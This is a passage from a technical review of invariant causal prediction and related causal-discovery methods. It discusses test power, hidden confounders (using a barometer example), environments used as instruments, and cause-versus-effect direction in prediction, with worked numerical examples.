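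This rule can miss a direct cause even when every direct cause responds to the environment and the test makes no errors, though they state that it always finds the direct causes under these conditions. Suppose X2 = X1 + noise, Y = X1 + X2 + noise, and the environment changes only the variance of X1. Both causes respond, but {X1} already passes the test, so {X1, X2} is not minimal. The rule returns X1, which is a true cause, but misses X2.

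With real data, the test will sometimes keep a set that is not invariant. This error can only remove features from ICP's answer, but it can add false causes to the other three. Patel's simulations with 1,000 features show both effects. His method first narrows the features to ten and then tests sets of up to four. With 500 samples, the test kept an average of 25 of the 210 four-feature sets and 0.8 of the ten single features. The smallest-set rule often stopped at one of those single features, while the intersection was empty. With 2,000 samples, the averages fell to 4 and 0. The smallest-set rule then found 53 percent of the direct causes, with 0.62 false ones per run, and the intersection found 41 percent with none.

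The two rules also behave differently when the environments do not disturb the direct causes. Patel scored each answer by the number of features it shared with the true set, divided by the number in either set. When he stopped disturbing the direct causes, the intersection's score fell from 0.41 to 0.03, because it returned almost nothing. The smallest-set rule's score fell only from 0.50 to 0.27. That higher score is little help to someone who has to act on the answer, because the output does not show which features are wrong. When the quality of the environments is in doubt, the intersection is the safer choice.

 

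Mogensen and colleagues guard against the same problem by testing the empty set at a much stricter level than the other sets, such as one in a million. If the environments do not clearly change the target's distribution, their method stops and returns nothing. This usually happened in their simulations with only a hundred observations.

### How far to trust a pass

A set passes when the test fails to reject it, which can happen because the set is invariant or because there is too little data to show that it isn't. A test's power is the probability that it rejects a set that is not invariant. In the running example, {Z} is not invariant, but to reject it, the quick test described earlier has to distinguish residual variances of 0.70 and 0.85. With 100 patients in each environment, a standard comparison of variances at the 5 percent level would detect that difference only about 16 percent of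 the time. A power of 80 percent would require roughly 860 patients per environment.

A test that fits a separate slope in each environment and compares them does much better on the same data. With 100 patients per environment, it would detect the difference between 0.667 and 0.833 about 79 percent of the time. So a pass means little until the analyst has worked out how large a difference her test would have detected.

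The test's power also depends on which other features are in the set. In Patel's comparison of test designs, the test he chose rejected every incomplete set of direct causes. But when he added an effect of the target to the full set of direct causes, the test rejected the result only 28 percent of the time, even though the environments had disturbed the effect's own mechanism. The direct causes already explain most of the target's variation, which leaves little for the test to detect the effect with, so a feature that passes only alongside strong predictors has barely been tested.

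A test that compares only slopes can keep an effect of Y however large the sample. Gu and colleagues give an example in which Y has variance 1 and its effect is s·Y plus noise of variance 1, where s is 0.5 in one environment and 2 in the other. The slope of Y on the effect is s/(s² + 1), which is 0.4 in both. A test of slopes or averages therefore keeps the effect, even though its dependence on Y is four times as strong in the second environment. The residual variances are 0.8 and 0.2, so a test that also compared variances would easily reject it.

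Peters and colleagues give a case that comparing variances also misses. An environment multiplies the noise in X by a random factor whose average square is 1. With a factor that is 0 half the time and √2 otherwise, for example, X has the same variance but half its values become exactly zero. If Y = X + noise, the variance of Y does not change either, so a test based on variances does not reject the empty set and ICP misses the cause.

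The opposite mistake, rejecting an invariant set, is a Type I error. It does the most damage when the rejected set consists of the direct causes. The two test designs that failed badly in Patel's simulations had Type I error rates of 0.493 and 1.000, against an intended 0.05. He ran each design 150 times, with ten features, 2,000 samples and five environments.

The design with the rate of 0.493 predicted Y from the pooled data, grouped records with similar predictions and compared the prediction errors between environments within each group. Records with the same prediction can have very different features, so the mix of features still differed between environments within the groups, and flaws in the prediction model looked like differences between environments. The generalised covariance measure, which rejected the true causes in every run, has to predict which environment a record came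 from as well as Y.

Patel attributes the failure of the generalised covariance measure to a lack of overlap. Strong interventions move the environments into different regions of the feature space, until the features almost determine the environment and few comparable records remain. This conflict is hard to avoid because strong interventions also make invariance informative. His design groups records by their features and shuffles the environment labels within each group. The grouping brought the error rate much closer to the intended one, but it also caused much of the test's low power to reject sets containing effects. A version without the grouping rejected the set of direct causes plus an effect 86 percent of the time, but its error rate reached 0.160 for one type of mechanism.

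Even a good test has to make many correct decisions to get the list right. In a smaller study with eight features and three direct causes, Patel's test kept the direct causes in all eight runs, but it rejected every smaller set in three of the eight runs with 500 samples, six with 1,000 and seven with 2,000.

Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, fit a model instead of testing sets one at a time. Each feature in the model either has a single coefficient in the target's equation, shared by all environments, or depends on the target, with a coefficient that can differ between environments. For features unrelated to the target, the choice between these roles depends on the model's prior settings, so a second step removes those features. The method works better on small samples partly because it relies on stronger assumptions, including that the direct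 causes are independent of one another.

### The cost of testing every set

Nguyen and Sabuncu timed ICP on simulated data with 1,000 samples. It took 0.06 seconds with six features, 30 seconds with fifteen and about half an hour with twenty-one. Each extra feature doubles the number of sets, so thirty features would take more than ten days.

Peters and colleagues describe two ways to stop early. If the empty set passes, or if two passing sets have no feature in common, the intersection of all passing sets is empty and no further test can change that. These shortcuts save time only when ICP returns the empty set. To confirm that a feature belongs to every passing set, the analyst still has to test all the sets that leave it out.

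Gu and colleagues proved that the search is NP-hard, which explains why nobody has found a fast method that always works. Their proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a pair of environments. Solving the puzzle means assigning true or false to each of several variables so that every condition in a list is met, where each condition offers three alternatives. They construct the environments so that each solution corresponds to exactly one set of features with the same non-zero coefficients in both. A fast method for finding such sets would therefore also solve the puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

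The construction uses exact covariances, so more data would not remove the difficulty. Gu and colleagues show that it remains even when the environments determine the answer, when each feature is correlated with only a few others, and when every set that is not invariant fails the test by a wide margin. But these are worst-case results, and the problem may be much easier on ordinary data.

Nguyen and Sabuncu's fastICP starts with all the features and removes up to two at a time, choosing the removal that makes the environments look most alike, until the remaining set passes. It then removes single features for as long as the set still passes, keeping the most accurate set at each step. It took 0.39 seconds with twenty-one features. Because it doesn't list every passing set, it can miss a rival set that would have changed the conclusion.

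The more common shortcut is to screen the features first and test only sets of those that remain. If screening removes a direct cause, the later tests cannot recover it. In Patel's simulations with 1,000 features and 2,000 samples, screening kept 84 percent of the direct causes, so the later tests could find at most that share.

### The yeast experiment

The yeast data described earlier allow a comparison of these methods on a real system. Peters and colleagues used the unmodified samples as one environment and the deletion strains as the other. They split the strains into three groups. To predict whether gene X affects gene Y, they used only the two groups that did not include the strain lacking X. They also left out any strain that lacked Y, because deleting Y is an intervention on the target.

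An effect counted as confirmed if deleting gene X pushed the activity of gene Y into the highest or lowest 1 percent of its range in unmodified yeast. ICP used a significance level of 0.01, corrected for the number of deleted genes. It made a prediction for a target only if at least one set fitted well, with a p-value above 0.1.

If the pairs were independent, random guessing would match ICP's six confirmed effects out of eight about once in 70,000 attempts. The result depends somewhat on the settings, since choosing the candidate genes by a different method gave five out of eight, and lowering the required p-value from 0.1 to 0.01 gave nine out of 21. Every version Peters and colleagues tried beat guessing, but the share confirmed ranged from 43 to 100 percent, and the version that reached 100 percent made only one prediction.

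ICP also missed nearly all of the effects. About 9 percent of all pairs meet the standard, so the roughly nine million pairs that could be checked with the deletions would include more than 800,000 effects.

Mogensen and colleagues applied their rule to the same data, testing only single genes as possible causes. The empty set passed for 3,631 of the 6,170 targets, so they searched no further for those. For the rest they reported 23 pairs, of which the deletions confirmed seven, or 30 percent. A stricter test of the empty set raised the confirmed share above 80 percent but left five pairs or fewer. They attributed the lower accuracy to their rule's dependence on statistical power, since ICP's guarantee does not depend on it. The standard of confirmation may also explain part of the gap, because an indirect effect can be real but too weak to reach the outer 1 percent.

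Nguyen and Sabuncu ranked the predictions of several methods by confidence. With fewer than eight predictions, the methods performed about equally well. With more than ten, fastICP did best, and 20 of its top 30 predictions were confirmed. FastICP could consider 100 candidate genes per target, while ICP considered ten, so its lead may come as much from the wider search as from the rule for choosing a set.

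## Checking for correlates that no observed environment disturbs

A feature can be the only one to pass the invariance test and still be neither a cause nor an effect of the target. This can happen when a hidden variable drives both the feature and the target, and no observed environment disturbs the link between the hidden variable and the feature. In the textbook example, low air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms, so the reading predicts storms, but holding the needle up would not prevent one.

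### The barometer at two stations

Suppose pressure is either low or high each day. A storm follows low pressure with probability 0.8 and high pressure with probability 0.1. The barometer reads pressure without error, and an analyst has records of the readings and storms but not of pressure itself. Station A has low pressure on 20 percent of days and station B on 50 percent. The last column of the table describes a faulty barometer at B, discussed below.

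| Storm rate | Station A | Station B | Station B, faulty needle |
|---|---|---|---|
| On all days | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| After a low reading | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.625 |
| After a high reading | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |

With working barometers, the empty set fails because the storm rate is 0.24 at A and 0.45 at B. The reading passes because the storm rate after each reading is the same at both stations. There are no other sets, so ICP returns the reading as a direct cause of storms. The rough check from Patel's theorem also detects no problem, because the number of passing sets is one, a power of two, and the shared feature, the reading, passes by itself. The theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes independent noise terms and so rules out hidden common causes.

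This example violates the assumption that no environment changes the target's mechanism. None of the measured variables causes storms, so in a model of those variables the storm's equation contains only noise. Pressure is part of that noise, and its distribution differs between A and B. Peters and colleagues require that, if the target has hidden direct causes, no environment acts on them or on anything that influences them, and that they are unconnected to the measured direct causes. The stations violate this requirement because they differ in pressure. If they had the same pressure distribution, the empty set would pass and ICP would return nothing, even though pressure would still be a hidden common cause.

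Now suppose the needle at B becomes faulty. On a random half of the days a fair coin sets it, and on the other days it follows pressure, so it agrees with pressure 75 percent of the time. The storm rate after a low reading is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625, and after a high reading it is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275. These rates differ from those at A, so the reading fails. The empty set still fails, and ICP returns nothing.

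Measuring pressure also removes the false answer. With working barometers, three sets pass: pressure alone, the reading alone, and the two together. The first two have no feature in common, so the intersection is empty and ICP again returns nothing, although pressure is a true cause. The rough check gives a warning this time, because three is not a power of two. The rule that reports every member of a minimal passing set would report both pressure and the reading, but the reading is not a cause. If the analyst measures pressure and the needle at B is faulty, the reading alone fails, the other two sets pass, and ICP correctly returns pressure.

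### What the observed environments cannot settle

A better test would not have helped the analyst who had only readings and storms, because two models fit those records equally well. In the pressure model, pressure drives both the needle and the storms. In the needle model, something other than pressure makes the needle low on 20 percent of days at A and 50 percent at B, and the needle causes storms with probability 0.8 when low and 0.1 when high. Under both models, 16 percent of days at A have a low reading and a storm, and every other combination also matches. But holding the needle up would prevent some storms under the needle model and none under the pressure model. *A Combinatorial Solution to Causal Compatibility* (2019) uses a direct-cause structure and a common-cause structure to illustrate observational equivalence, meaning that both structures can produce the same correlations.

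The limit is general, and its proof is short.

1. Let M1 and M2 be two causal models that give the same distribution in every observed environment. The feature is a cause of the target in M1 but not in M2.
2. Any dataset from those environments, whatever its size, is then equally probable under both models.
3. A procedure's answer depends only on the dataset, and perhaps on some random numbers of its own. It therefore answers "cause" with the same probability p under both models.
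4. That answer is wrong under M2, so the procedure errs there with probability p. Under M1 it fails to give the right answer with probability 1 − p. These two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

A procedure that avoids errors by declining to answer has to decline nearly always. If it may be wrong at most 5 percent of the time under each model, it can answer "cause" at most 5 percent of the time and "not a cause" at most 5 percent, so it must decline at least 90 percent of the time. ICP never answers "not a cause", but if its 5 percent guarantee covered both barometer models, it could still find the cause in the needle model at most 5 percent of the time. It does better only because its assumptions exclude the pressure model, under which its guarantee doesn't hold.

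The argument does not depend on sample size, so longer records from A and B would not help. Another station helps only if the two models predict different data there. At a station with low pressure on 35 percent of days and a working barometer, both models predict a storm rate of 0.345 overall, 0.8 after low readings and 0.1 after high ones. Even a thousand such stations would not distinguish the models. The faulty needle would, because only the needle model predicts that the storm rates after low and high readings would stay at 0.8 and 0.1.

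Even a deliberate experiment can fail to distinguish between causal hypotheses. *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* (2012) considers the hypotheses that X causes Y and that X and Y are causally separate. Randomizing Y can't distinguish them, because X would then be independent of Y under both. Similarly, if someone could start and stop storms at random, storms would be unrelated to readings under both barometer models.

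Eberhardt (2013), in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, constructs a harder case using two models of three measured variables, x, y and z, which each take the value 0 or 1. In both models, x influences y, y influences z, one hidden variable influences x and z, and another influences y and z. x also influences z directly in one model but not the other. Eberhardt chose the probabilities so that the models agree in passive data and in every experiment that sets only one of the three variables. They differ only when someone sets both x and y. When x is set to 0 and y to 1, the probability that z is 1 is 0.7775 in the model with the direct influence and 0.8 in the other.

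In his third model, x influences z directly, but no experiment on the measured variables can reveal this. When y is 1, changing x from 0 to 1 makes z more likely for some values of the hidden variables and less likely for others, and these changes average to zero. So x is a direct cause of z on Woodward's definition only if the list of variables includes the hidden ones.

*Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables* (2024) identifies which structures can be told apart. Some remain indistinguishable even under the most informative experiments on the measured variables. The rest can be separated by much weaker experiments that fix some variables while observing others. But this result concerns all the data that each structure could produce, so two particular models, such as Eberhardt's, can still produce the same data even when their structures are distinguishable.

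### Assumptions in place of observations

The standard reply is correct that nobody does causal inference without assumptions and that a well-chosen assumption excludes one of the two models. The proof covers only pairs of models that an analyst considers possible, so if she can rule out one of them, the data may identify the other.

Linearity is an assumption of this kind. Suppose raising x by 1 raises y by a, raising y by 1 raises z by b, and x also has a direct effect c on z. An experiment that sets x gives a and the total effect on z, which is ab + c. A separate experiment that sets y gives b, and subtracting ab from the total effect gives c. As Eberhardt explains, linearity therefore makes the joint experiment on x and y unnecessary.

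If the assumption is false, the answer can be wrong without any sign of it. In Eberhardt's first two models, changing x from 0 to 1 raises the probability that y is 1 by 0.3 and the probability that z is 1 by 0.09. Changing y from 0 to 1 raises the probability that z is 1 by 0.15. The subtraction gives a direct effect of x on z of 0.09 − 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 in both models, but in one of them x has no direct effect on z, as the joint experiment would have shown.

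The barometer records lead to different conclusions under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Conclusion about the reading | What someone could observe instead |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden cause of storms differs between A and B | It causes storms | Pressure at both stations |
| Faithfulness: every independence in the data follows from the causal structure | It causes storms, directly or indirectly | Days when the needle and pressure disagree |
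| Nothing passes from the needle to the weather | It does not cause storms | Storms at a station where a coin sets the needle |

The first two assumptions are false in this example, and only the third, which comes from physics, gives the right answer. The records from A and B give no reason to prefer one assumption over another. The physics of barometers is common knowledge, but an analyst studying an unfamiliar protein may have nothing similar to rely on.

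Faithfulness matters here because Peters and colleagues rely on it to show that ICP still selects only direct or indirect causes when hidden variables break its other assumptions. An exact copy violates faithfulness, as do influences that cancel exactly. Storms are independent of the station given the reading only because the reading carries the same information as pressure.

Defenders of faithfulness reply that exact coincidences have probability zero if the strengths of the influences vary continuously. Eberhardt notes that philosophers have not had much sympathy for this defence. It is particularly weak for measuring instruments, because their makers design them to copy the quantity they measure. Even an inexact copy can cause trouble. Suppose that the barometer misreads pressure on 1 percent of days at both stations. The storm rate after a low reading is then 0.773 at A and 0.793 at B,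 so the reading would fail with unlimited data. But a test at the 5 percent level would need about 60 years of daily records from both stations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Analysts can at least make the assumption specific enough to debate. For each feature that passes the stability test, they can name the hidden variables most likely to cause both it and the target, and ask whether any of those variables differed between the environments. They should also ask whether any environment changed the feature without changing the hidden variable. If none did, the feature's stability is no evidence against a common cause. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) gives an example in which one feature is an effect of a hidden cause of the target, and the given environments alone do not reveal this. With suitable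 environments, its method can recover the target's measured direct causes and the measured causes of the hidden variable, which serve as substitutes for that variable.

### Environments that work as instruments

If an environment shifts a feature but not the hidden cause, an analyst can recover the feature's effect without measuring that cause. Economists call such a source of variation an instrumental variable, or instrument. It must change the feature, be independent of the hidden cause, and influence the target only through the feature. Bühlmann calls hidden confounding perhaps the most prominent violation of ICP's assumptions, and treats the environments themselves as the instruments.

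In the earlier example with a hidden variable, X = H + U and Y = X + H + N_Y. The true effect of X on Y is 1, and H is unmeasured. If H, U and N_Y each have variance 1, an ordinary regression of Y on X gives 1.5, because X also carries information about H. Now suppose a second environment raises the mean of X by 2, and the analyst divides the rise in the mean of Y by the rise in the mean of X.

| What the second environment changes | Rise in the mean of X | Rise in the mean of Y | Ratio |
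|---|---|---|---|
| U rises by 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| H rises by 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| U and H each rise by 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

The ratio equals the true effect only when H does not change between environments. Stations A and B do not meet this condition. From A to B, the storm rate rises by 0.21 and the share of low readings by 0.3, so the ratio is 0.7, as if forcing the needle low raised the chance of a storm from 0.1 to 0.8. A third station with the same weather as A would be a valid instrument if someone there tossed a coin each day and forced the needle low on heads. Compared with A, low readings would rise from 20 to 60 percent of days while the storm rate stayed at 0.24, so the ratio would be zero, which is the true effect.

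Peters and colleagues use the same idea in the weaker form of their test. For each set of features, it checks whether subtracting some linear combination of them from Y leaves a remainder with the same distribution in every environment. The ordinary test also requires the remainder to be independent of the features, which rarely holds when there is a hidden common cause.

Suppose the second environment raises the variance of U from 1 to 4 and changes nothing else. With a coefficient g, the remainder Y − gX equals (2 − g)H + (1 − g)U + N_Y.

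- With g = 0, which represents the empty set, its variance is 6 in the first environment and 9 in the second.
- With g = 1.5, the answer from ordinary regression in the first environment, the variances are 1.5 and 2.25.
- With g = 1, the variance is 2 in both.

Only g = 1 removes U, so it is the only coefficient that passes. The test therefore shows that X is a cause and how large its effect is.

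At the true coefficients, the remainder contains only the hidden cause and the target's noise, and a valid instrument affects neither. The true direct causes therefore pass, and ICP's guarantee against false causes still holds, even if the target influences the features in return. The classical method, two-stage least squares, does not allow such feedback. It also needs an instrument that shifts the average of the features, and a single instrument can handle only one feature. Peters and colleagues prove that with the weaker test, one environment can be enough for any number of features, for example if it adds independent noise to each of them. However, the weaker test can take a lot of computation, because the analyst may have to try a grid of coefficients whose size grows exponentially with the number of features.

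Stronger assumptions make the calculation much easier. The review *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes backShift, a method that assumes linear effects and environments that only add shifts to the variables. Subtracting the covariances in one environment from those in another then removes the hidden causes' contributions. In the example, the variance of X rises from 2 to 5 and its covariance with Y from 3 to 6. H contributes 1 to the variance and 2 to the covariance in both environments, so these contributions cancel, and the ratio of the differences, 3/3, gives the true effect of 1. *Causal Dantzig* (2017) also works with additive shifts and relies on a related property, which it calls inner-product invariance. The covariance between X and the remainder Y − gX has to be the same in both environments, so 3 − 2g = 6 − 5g, which again gives g = 1.

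All of these methods need the hidden cause to stay the same across environments, and the data may not show whether it did. Kivva, Akbari and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments* with an example in which H and U swap roles, so that U becomes the hidden common cause and H becomes the noise in X. The equation Y = 2X − U + N_Y then produces the same data as the original one, because both reduce to Y = 2H + U + N_Y, but the effect of X is now 2 instead of 1. If the distributions of both H and U may change between environments, no amount of data can distinguish the two models, however many environments it comes from, because the swap works in each one.

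An analyst who knows that only U's distribution changed can conclude that the effect is 1. Kivva and colleagues show that if the analyst knows that one of the two distributions changed, but not which, two candidates remain, here 1 and 2, provided that the noise is not normally distributed. In their simulations, which varied one part of the model at a time, their estimates approached the true effect as the samples grew, while ordinary regression was biased at every sample size. With small samples, though, their estimates varied more than those from regression.

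*Outstrumental Variable Regression* (2026) allows the distributions of both the feature and the hidden cause to change, and assumes a linear effect that is the same in every environment. Both models in the exchange satisfy that assumption, so it cannot identify the effect on its own. A method for this setting needs another restriction that excludes one of them.

Borriero and colleagues compared tests on simulated data with two targets, eight features and five hidden variables. Two of the hidden variables each influenced both a target and one of that target's direct causes. With 1,000 records, the ordinary test found the correct set of causes in 18 percent of 50 runs, while a test that allowed for hidden common causes found it in 92 percent. The second test had a considerable advantage because it received a valid instrument for each of the two affected features.

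Borriero and colleagues also analyzed measurements of eleven signalling molecules in cells, taken under two experimental conditions. For the targets P38 and Erk, the ordinary test selected Jnk, PKC and Akt as causes. When they hid Jnk, PKC and Akt no longer passed. They then chose four other molecules as instruments, and the test that allows for hidden common causes accepted PKC and Akt again, with a p-value of 0.55. They based that choice, and their suspicion that Jnk was a common cause, on an existing map of how these molecules interact. The result therefore depends on the map being right, and the p-value shows only that the test found no conflict with the data.

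## Checking for effects of the target among the stable features

An effect of the target can pass the invariance test when no environment changes how that effect arises. Like the barometer reading, it can be an excellent predictor, but changing it does not affect the target. To recognize such a feature, an analyst has to ask whether it causes the target or results from it.

### Why the direction matters

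In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) distinguish between causal prediction (predicting an effect from its cause) and anticausal prediction (predicting a cause from its effect). They assume that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect does not depend on the distribution of the cause, so if that distribution changes, there is no reason to expect the mechanism to change.

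When X causes Y, the mechanism is P(Y | X). This is exactly what a predictor needs, so it should carry over to places where X is distributed differently. When Y causes X, the mechanism is P(X | Y), and the predictor has to reverse it with Bayes' rule:

P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y) / P(X)

The answer now depends on P(Y), which is how common each value of the target is, as well as on the mechanism.

Suppose a disease produces a symptom in 90 percent of the people who have it (a sensitivity of 0.9), and 10 percent of people without the disease also show the symptom (a false-positive rate of 0.1).

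| Prevalence of the disease | Chance of disease with the symptom | Chance of disease without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18/0.26 = 0.692 | 0.02/0.74 = 0.027 |
| 0.05 | 0.045/0.14 = 0.321 | 0.005/0.86 = 0.006 |

If the prevalence is 0.2 in every hospital on record, the chance of disease given the symptom is 0.692 in all of them, and the symptom looks as stable as a cause. In a hospital with a prevalence of 0.05 the chance is only 0.321, although the disease produces the symptom exactly as before. (A change in prevalence is a change to the target itself, which has its own check later.)

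Treating the symptom would not cure anyone in either hospital. If a drug suppressed the symptom in every patient at the hospital where prevalence is 0.2, 20 percent of them would still have the disease. Someone relying on the records would predict 2.7 percent, because that was the disease rate among patients who had no symptom before the drug.

### Effects that pass on their own

ICP would not return this symptom as a cause. The symptom multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so if the sensitivity and false-positive rate are fixed, the chance of disease given the symptom can match in two hospitals only if they have the same prevalence. In that case the empty set also passes the stability test, and ICP returns nothing because it keeps only the variables common to every set that passes. An analyst who tested only the symptom would not see that the empty set passes, and could mistake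 the symptom for a cause.

The way hospitals admit patients can remove this protection. Suppose 20 percent of the population has the disease. One hospital examines a random sample, and another examines everyone with the symptom but only a quarter of the people without it. The disease rate is 20 percent in the first hospital and 42 percent in the second, so the empty set fails. The chance of disease is still 0.692 with the symptom and 0.027 without it in both hospitals, because admission to the second depended only on the symptom. The symptom therefore passes, and ICP wrongly returns it as a direct cause. This breaks the earlier rule that environments must not depend on an effect of the target, since the symptom helped determine which hospital's records a patient ended up in.

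An effect can also pass alone if it records the target without error. Suppose that in the running example nobody measured the pollen exposure X, so Z is the only feature available, and that the symptom form is perfectly accurate, so Z = Y. Then {Z} passes in any environment because Z determines Y. The empty set fails because Y varies more in environment B than in A, so ICP returns Z as a direct cause of Y. As with the barometer, ICP's assumptions fail because an unmeasured cause differs between environments. If the analyst measured X, ICP would return nothing.

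A small recording error makes little practical difference. If the noise in Z has a variance of 0.01, the slope of Y on Z is 0.995 in A and 0.998 in B. A comparison of slopes would need about 6,100 patients per environment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Medical records can easily contain near-copies like this, such as a prescription for a drug that doctors use only for the disease in question.

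*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of IRM in text classification, points out that a stable mechanism does not always give a stable best predictor when relevant causes are unmeasured. The changing slope of Y on Z in the original example is one such case.

### An environment that disturbs the effect

An effect of the target can also pass the stability test alongside the measured causes. Z did so in {X, Z} because patients fill in the form equally well in A and B.

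We now add an environment C with the same pollen exposure as A but a less reliable form, so that the variance w of the noise in Z is 4 instead of 1. By the same calculation as before, the best guess for Y is X + (Z − X)/(1 + w). The coefficients in C are therefore 0.8 on X and 0.2 on Z, instead of 0.5 on each as in A and B, and the residual variance is 0.8 instead of 0.5.

The set {X, Z} now fails. Regressing Y on X still gives a slope of 1 and a residual variance of 1 in all three environments, and {X} is the only set that passes. Environment B is still necessary, because Y has the same variance in A and C. With only those two environments, the empty set would pass and ICP would return nothing.

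The disturbance also has to be large enough to detect. With 100 patients each in A and C, a comparison of the coefficients on Z would detect the change from 0.5 to 0.2 more than 99 percent of the time. If the new form had raised w only to 1.2, the coefficient would be 0.455, and the comparison would detect this change about 10 percent of the time.

Even without an environment like C, an analyst can get evidence about which features are effects by regressing each feature on the target. The slope of Z on Y is 1 in both A and B, with the same residual variance, while the slope of X on Y rises from 0.5 to 0.8. So Z is stable given Y, but Y is not stable given Z alone, which is what we would expect if Z were an effect whose mechanism stayed fixed. X has the opposite pattern, as we would expect of a cause.

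This comparison is informative only if the target's distribution varies between environments, because otherwise a feature can be stable in both directions. It also fails when hospitals select patients by the symptom. In the hospital that favoured patients with the symptom, 97 percent of patients with the disease have the symptom, compared with 90 percent in the other hospital. The frequency of the symptom given the disease therefore differs between the hospitals, but the frequency of the disease given the symptom does not, so the symptom looks like a cause.

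### Whether an image causes its label

A disease clearly causes its symptoms, but researchers disagree about the causal direction between images and their labels. Schölkopf and colleagues use a handwritten digit as an example of anticausal prediction, since a person's intention to write a 7 guides the hand that produces the image. In *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) hold that most machine-learning tasks are anticausal in this way.

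Arjovsky and colleagues take the opposite view, partly through a dialogue between two fictional students. They argue that a label is usually an annotation by people who looked at the pixels and wrote down what they saw, so the pixels caused the label. If several annotators check each image, the pixels nearly determine the label, and P(Y | X) should be much the same in every environment. They suggest this is why ordinary training works so well on such tasks. They accept that some labels don't come from the input, such as the result of a tumour biopsy paired with an X-ray of the same patient.

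Both accounts can be true of the same image because they concern different targets. If someone adds a stroke that turns a 1 into a 7 before annotation, the annotators will label it 7, even though the writer meant 1. The image is an effect of the writer's intention and a cause of the annotation. To determine the causal direction in a given dataset, an analyst needs to find out how its labels were made.

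The data alone may not show whether a stable feature is a cause or an effect of the target. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyze a model in which a label of +1 or −1 causes the stable features. Each feature equals the label times a fixed mean, plus normal noise. But the same data could arise if the features came first and the label followed a logistic regression on them, so Rosenfeld and colleagues call the two directions "a priori indistinguishable". For example, suppose the two labels are equally common and there is one stable feature, with a mean of 1 and a noise variance of 1. A feature value of 1 then gives a probability of 0.88 that the label is +1, whichever came first.

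Their remark relies on the label having the same frequency in every environment, which their model assumes. Suppose that only 10 percent of labels were +1 in another environment. If the label causes the feature, the probability of a +1 label given a feature value of 1 would fall to 0.45. If the feature causes the label, and only the feature's distribution had changed, that probability would still be 0.88. Environments with different label frequencies can therefore distinguish the two causal directions, as long as the mechanism between feature and label stays the same.

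### Which kind of invariance suits which direction

The direction also affects what kind of stability to demand of a trained model. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) start from the common practice of testing a model by changing something irrelevant in the input and seeing whether the prediction changes. They call a predictor counterfactually invariant to an attribute if changing the attribute, along with everything in the input that depends on it, would not have changed the prediction.

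Real datasets don't contain both versions of a document, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that ordinary data can check:

- **The label causes the text.** A film reviewer's star rating, for example, shapes what the reviewer writes. Among cases with the same label, the prediction must be independent of the attribute.
- **The text causes the label.** Readers, for example, vote on whether a review is helpful. If a hidden common cause links the attribute to the label, the prediction must be independent of the attribute across all cases.

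If the text causes the label but the link between the attribute and the label comes from how the dataset was selected, the same-label condition applies again, provided that link is purely spurious. These conditions are all necessary for counterfactual invariance, but not sufficient.

The two conditions usually conflict. Suppose the label is 1 for 70 percent of reviews with some attribute and 30 percent of reviews without it. A predictor that is always right meets the same-label condition, but it predicts 1 more often for reviews with the attribute, so it breaks the condition that covers all cases. To meet that condition, it would have to make mistakes.

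Veitch and colleagues tested this by training BERT, a language model, with a penalty for breaking one condition or the other. In reviews where the score caused the text, they altered the spelling of "the" and "a" so that it was associated with the score. With the penalty that matched the causal direction, switching the spelling changed the predicted label in 1.4 percent of cases. The lowest rate with the other penalty was 2.8 percent, and strong versions of that penalty also reduced accuracy. In another test, the label was the product category, which influences what reviewers write. The mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives than it was with no penalty.

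The researchers found a similar pattern in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The people who created it were given a label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the label caused the text. Because they often used words like "not" in contradictions, models learn to rely on those words. The matching penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the model did worst, while the mismatched one was no better than ordinary training. These tests are good evidence for the theory because the researchers knew how the labels were produced. However, the method requires measuring the irrelevant attribute, or at least a proxy for it.

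Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, use several environments to extend the idea to irrelevant factors that nobody has measured. Their main example is a model that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, at 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance varied between clinics, possibly because lighting, cameras and the use of eye drops differed.

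They assume that such factors affect the features but not the target, that a hidden common cause links the factors to the target, and that environments differ only in the distribution of that common cause. They prove that every causal structure meeting these conditions belongs to one of three families, each with its own form of invariance. In the table, a representation is the set of quantities a model computes from the input and uses to make its prediction.

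| Family | Example | What should stay the same across environments |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal: the target causes the stable part of the features | Retinopathy from a photograph | The representation's distribution, given the target |
| Confounded descendant: the features include the target's causes, and a hidden variable influences those causes | Disease from a large set of medical tests | The target's distribution, given the representation |
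| Confounded outcome: the features cause the target, and a hidden variable also influences it | Whether readers find a review helpful | The representation's distribution overall |

Only the confounded-descendant family has the kind of invariance that ICP tests for. In the anticausal family, a successful method keeps effects of the target as features. For example, damaged blood vessels are a sign of retinopathy, and the model should use them wherever the photograph was taken.

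This is compatible with the earlier theorem that only the direct causes are safe under arbitrary changes to the features. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, explain that the two results allow different changes. When every feature is an effect of the target and environments may disturb any of them, the rule "use only the direct causes" leaves no features to predict with. If only a hidden common cause may vary, some effects remain stable. A paper on anticausal data may therefore describe a feature as invariant even though changing it would not affect the target.

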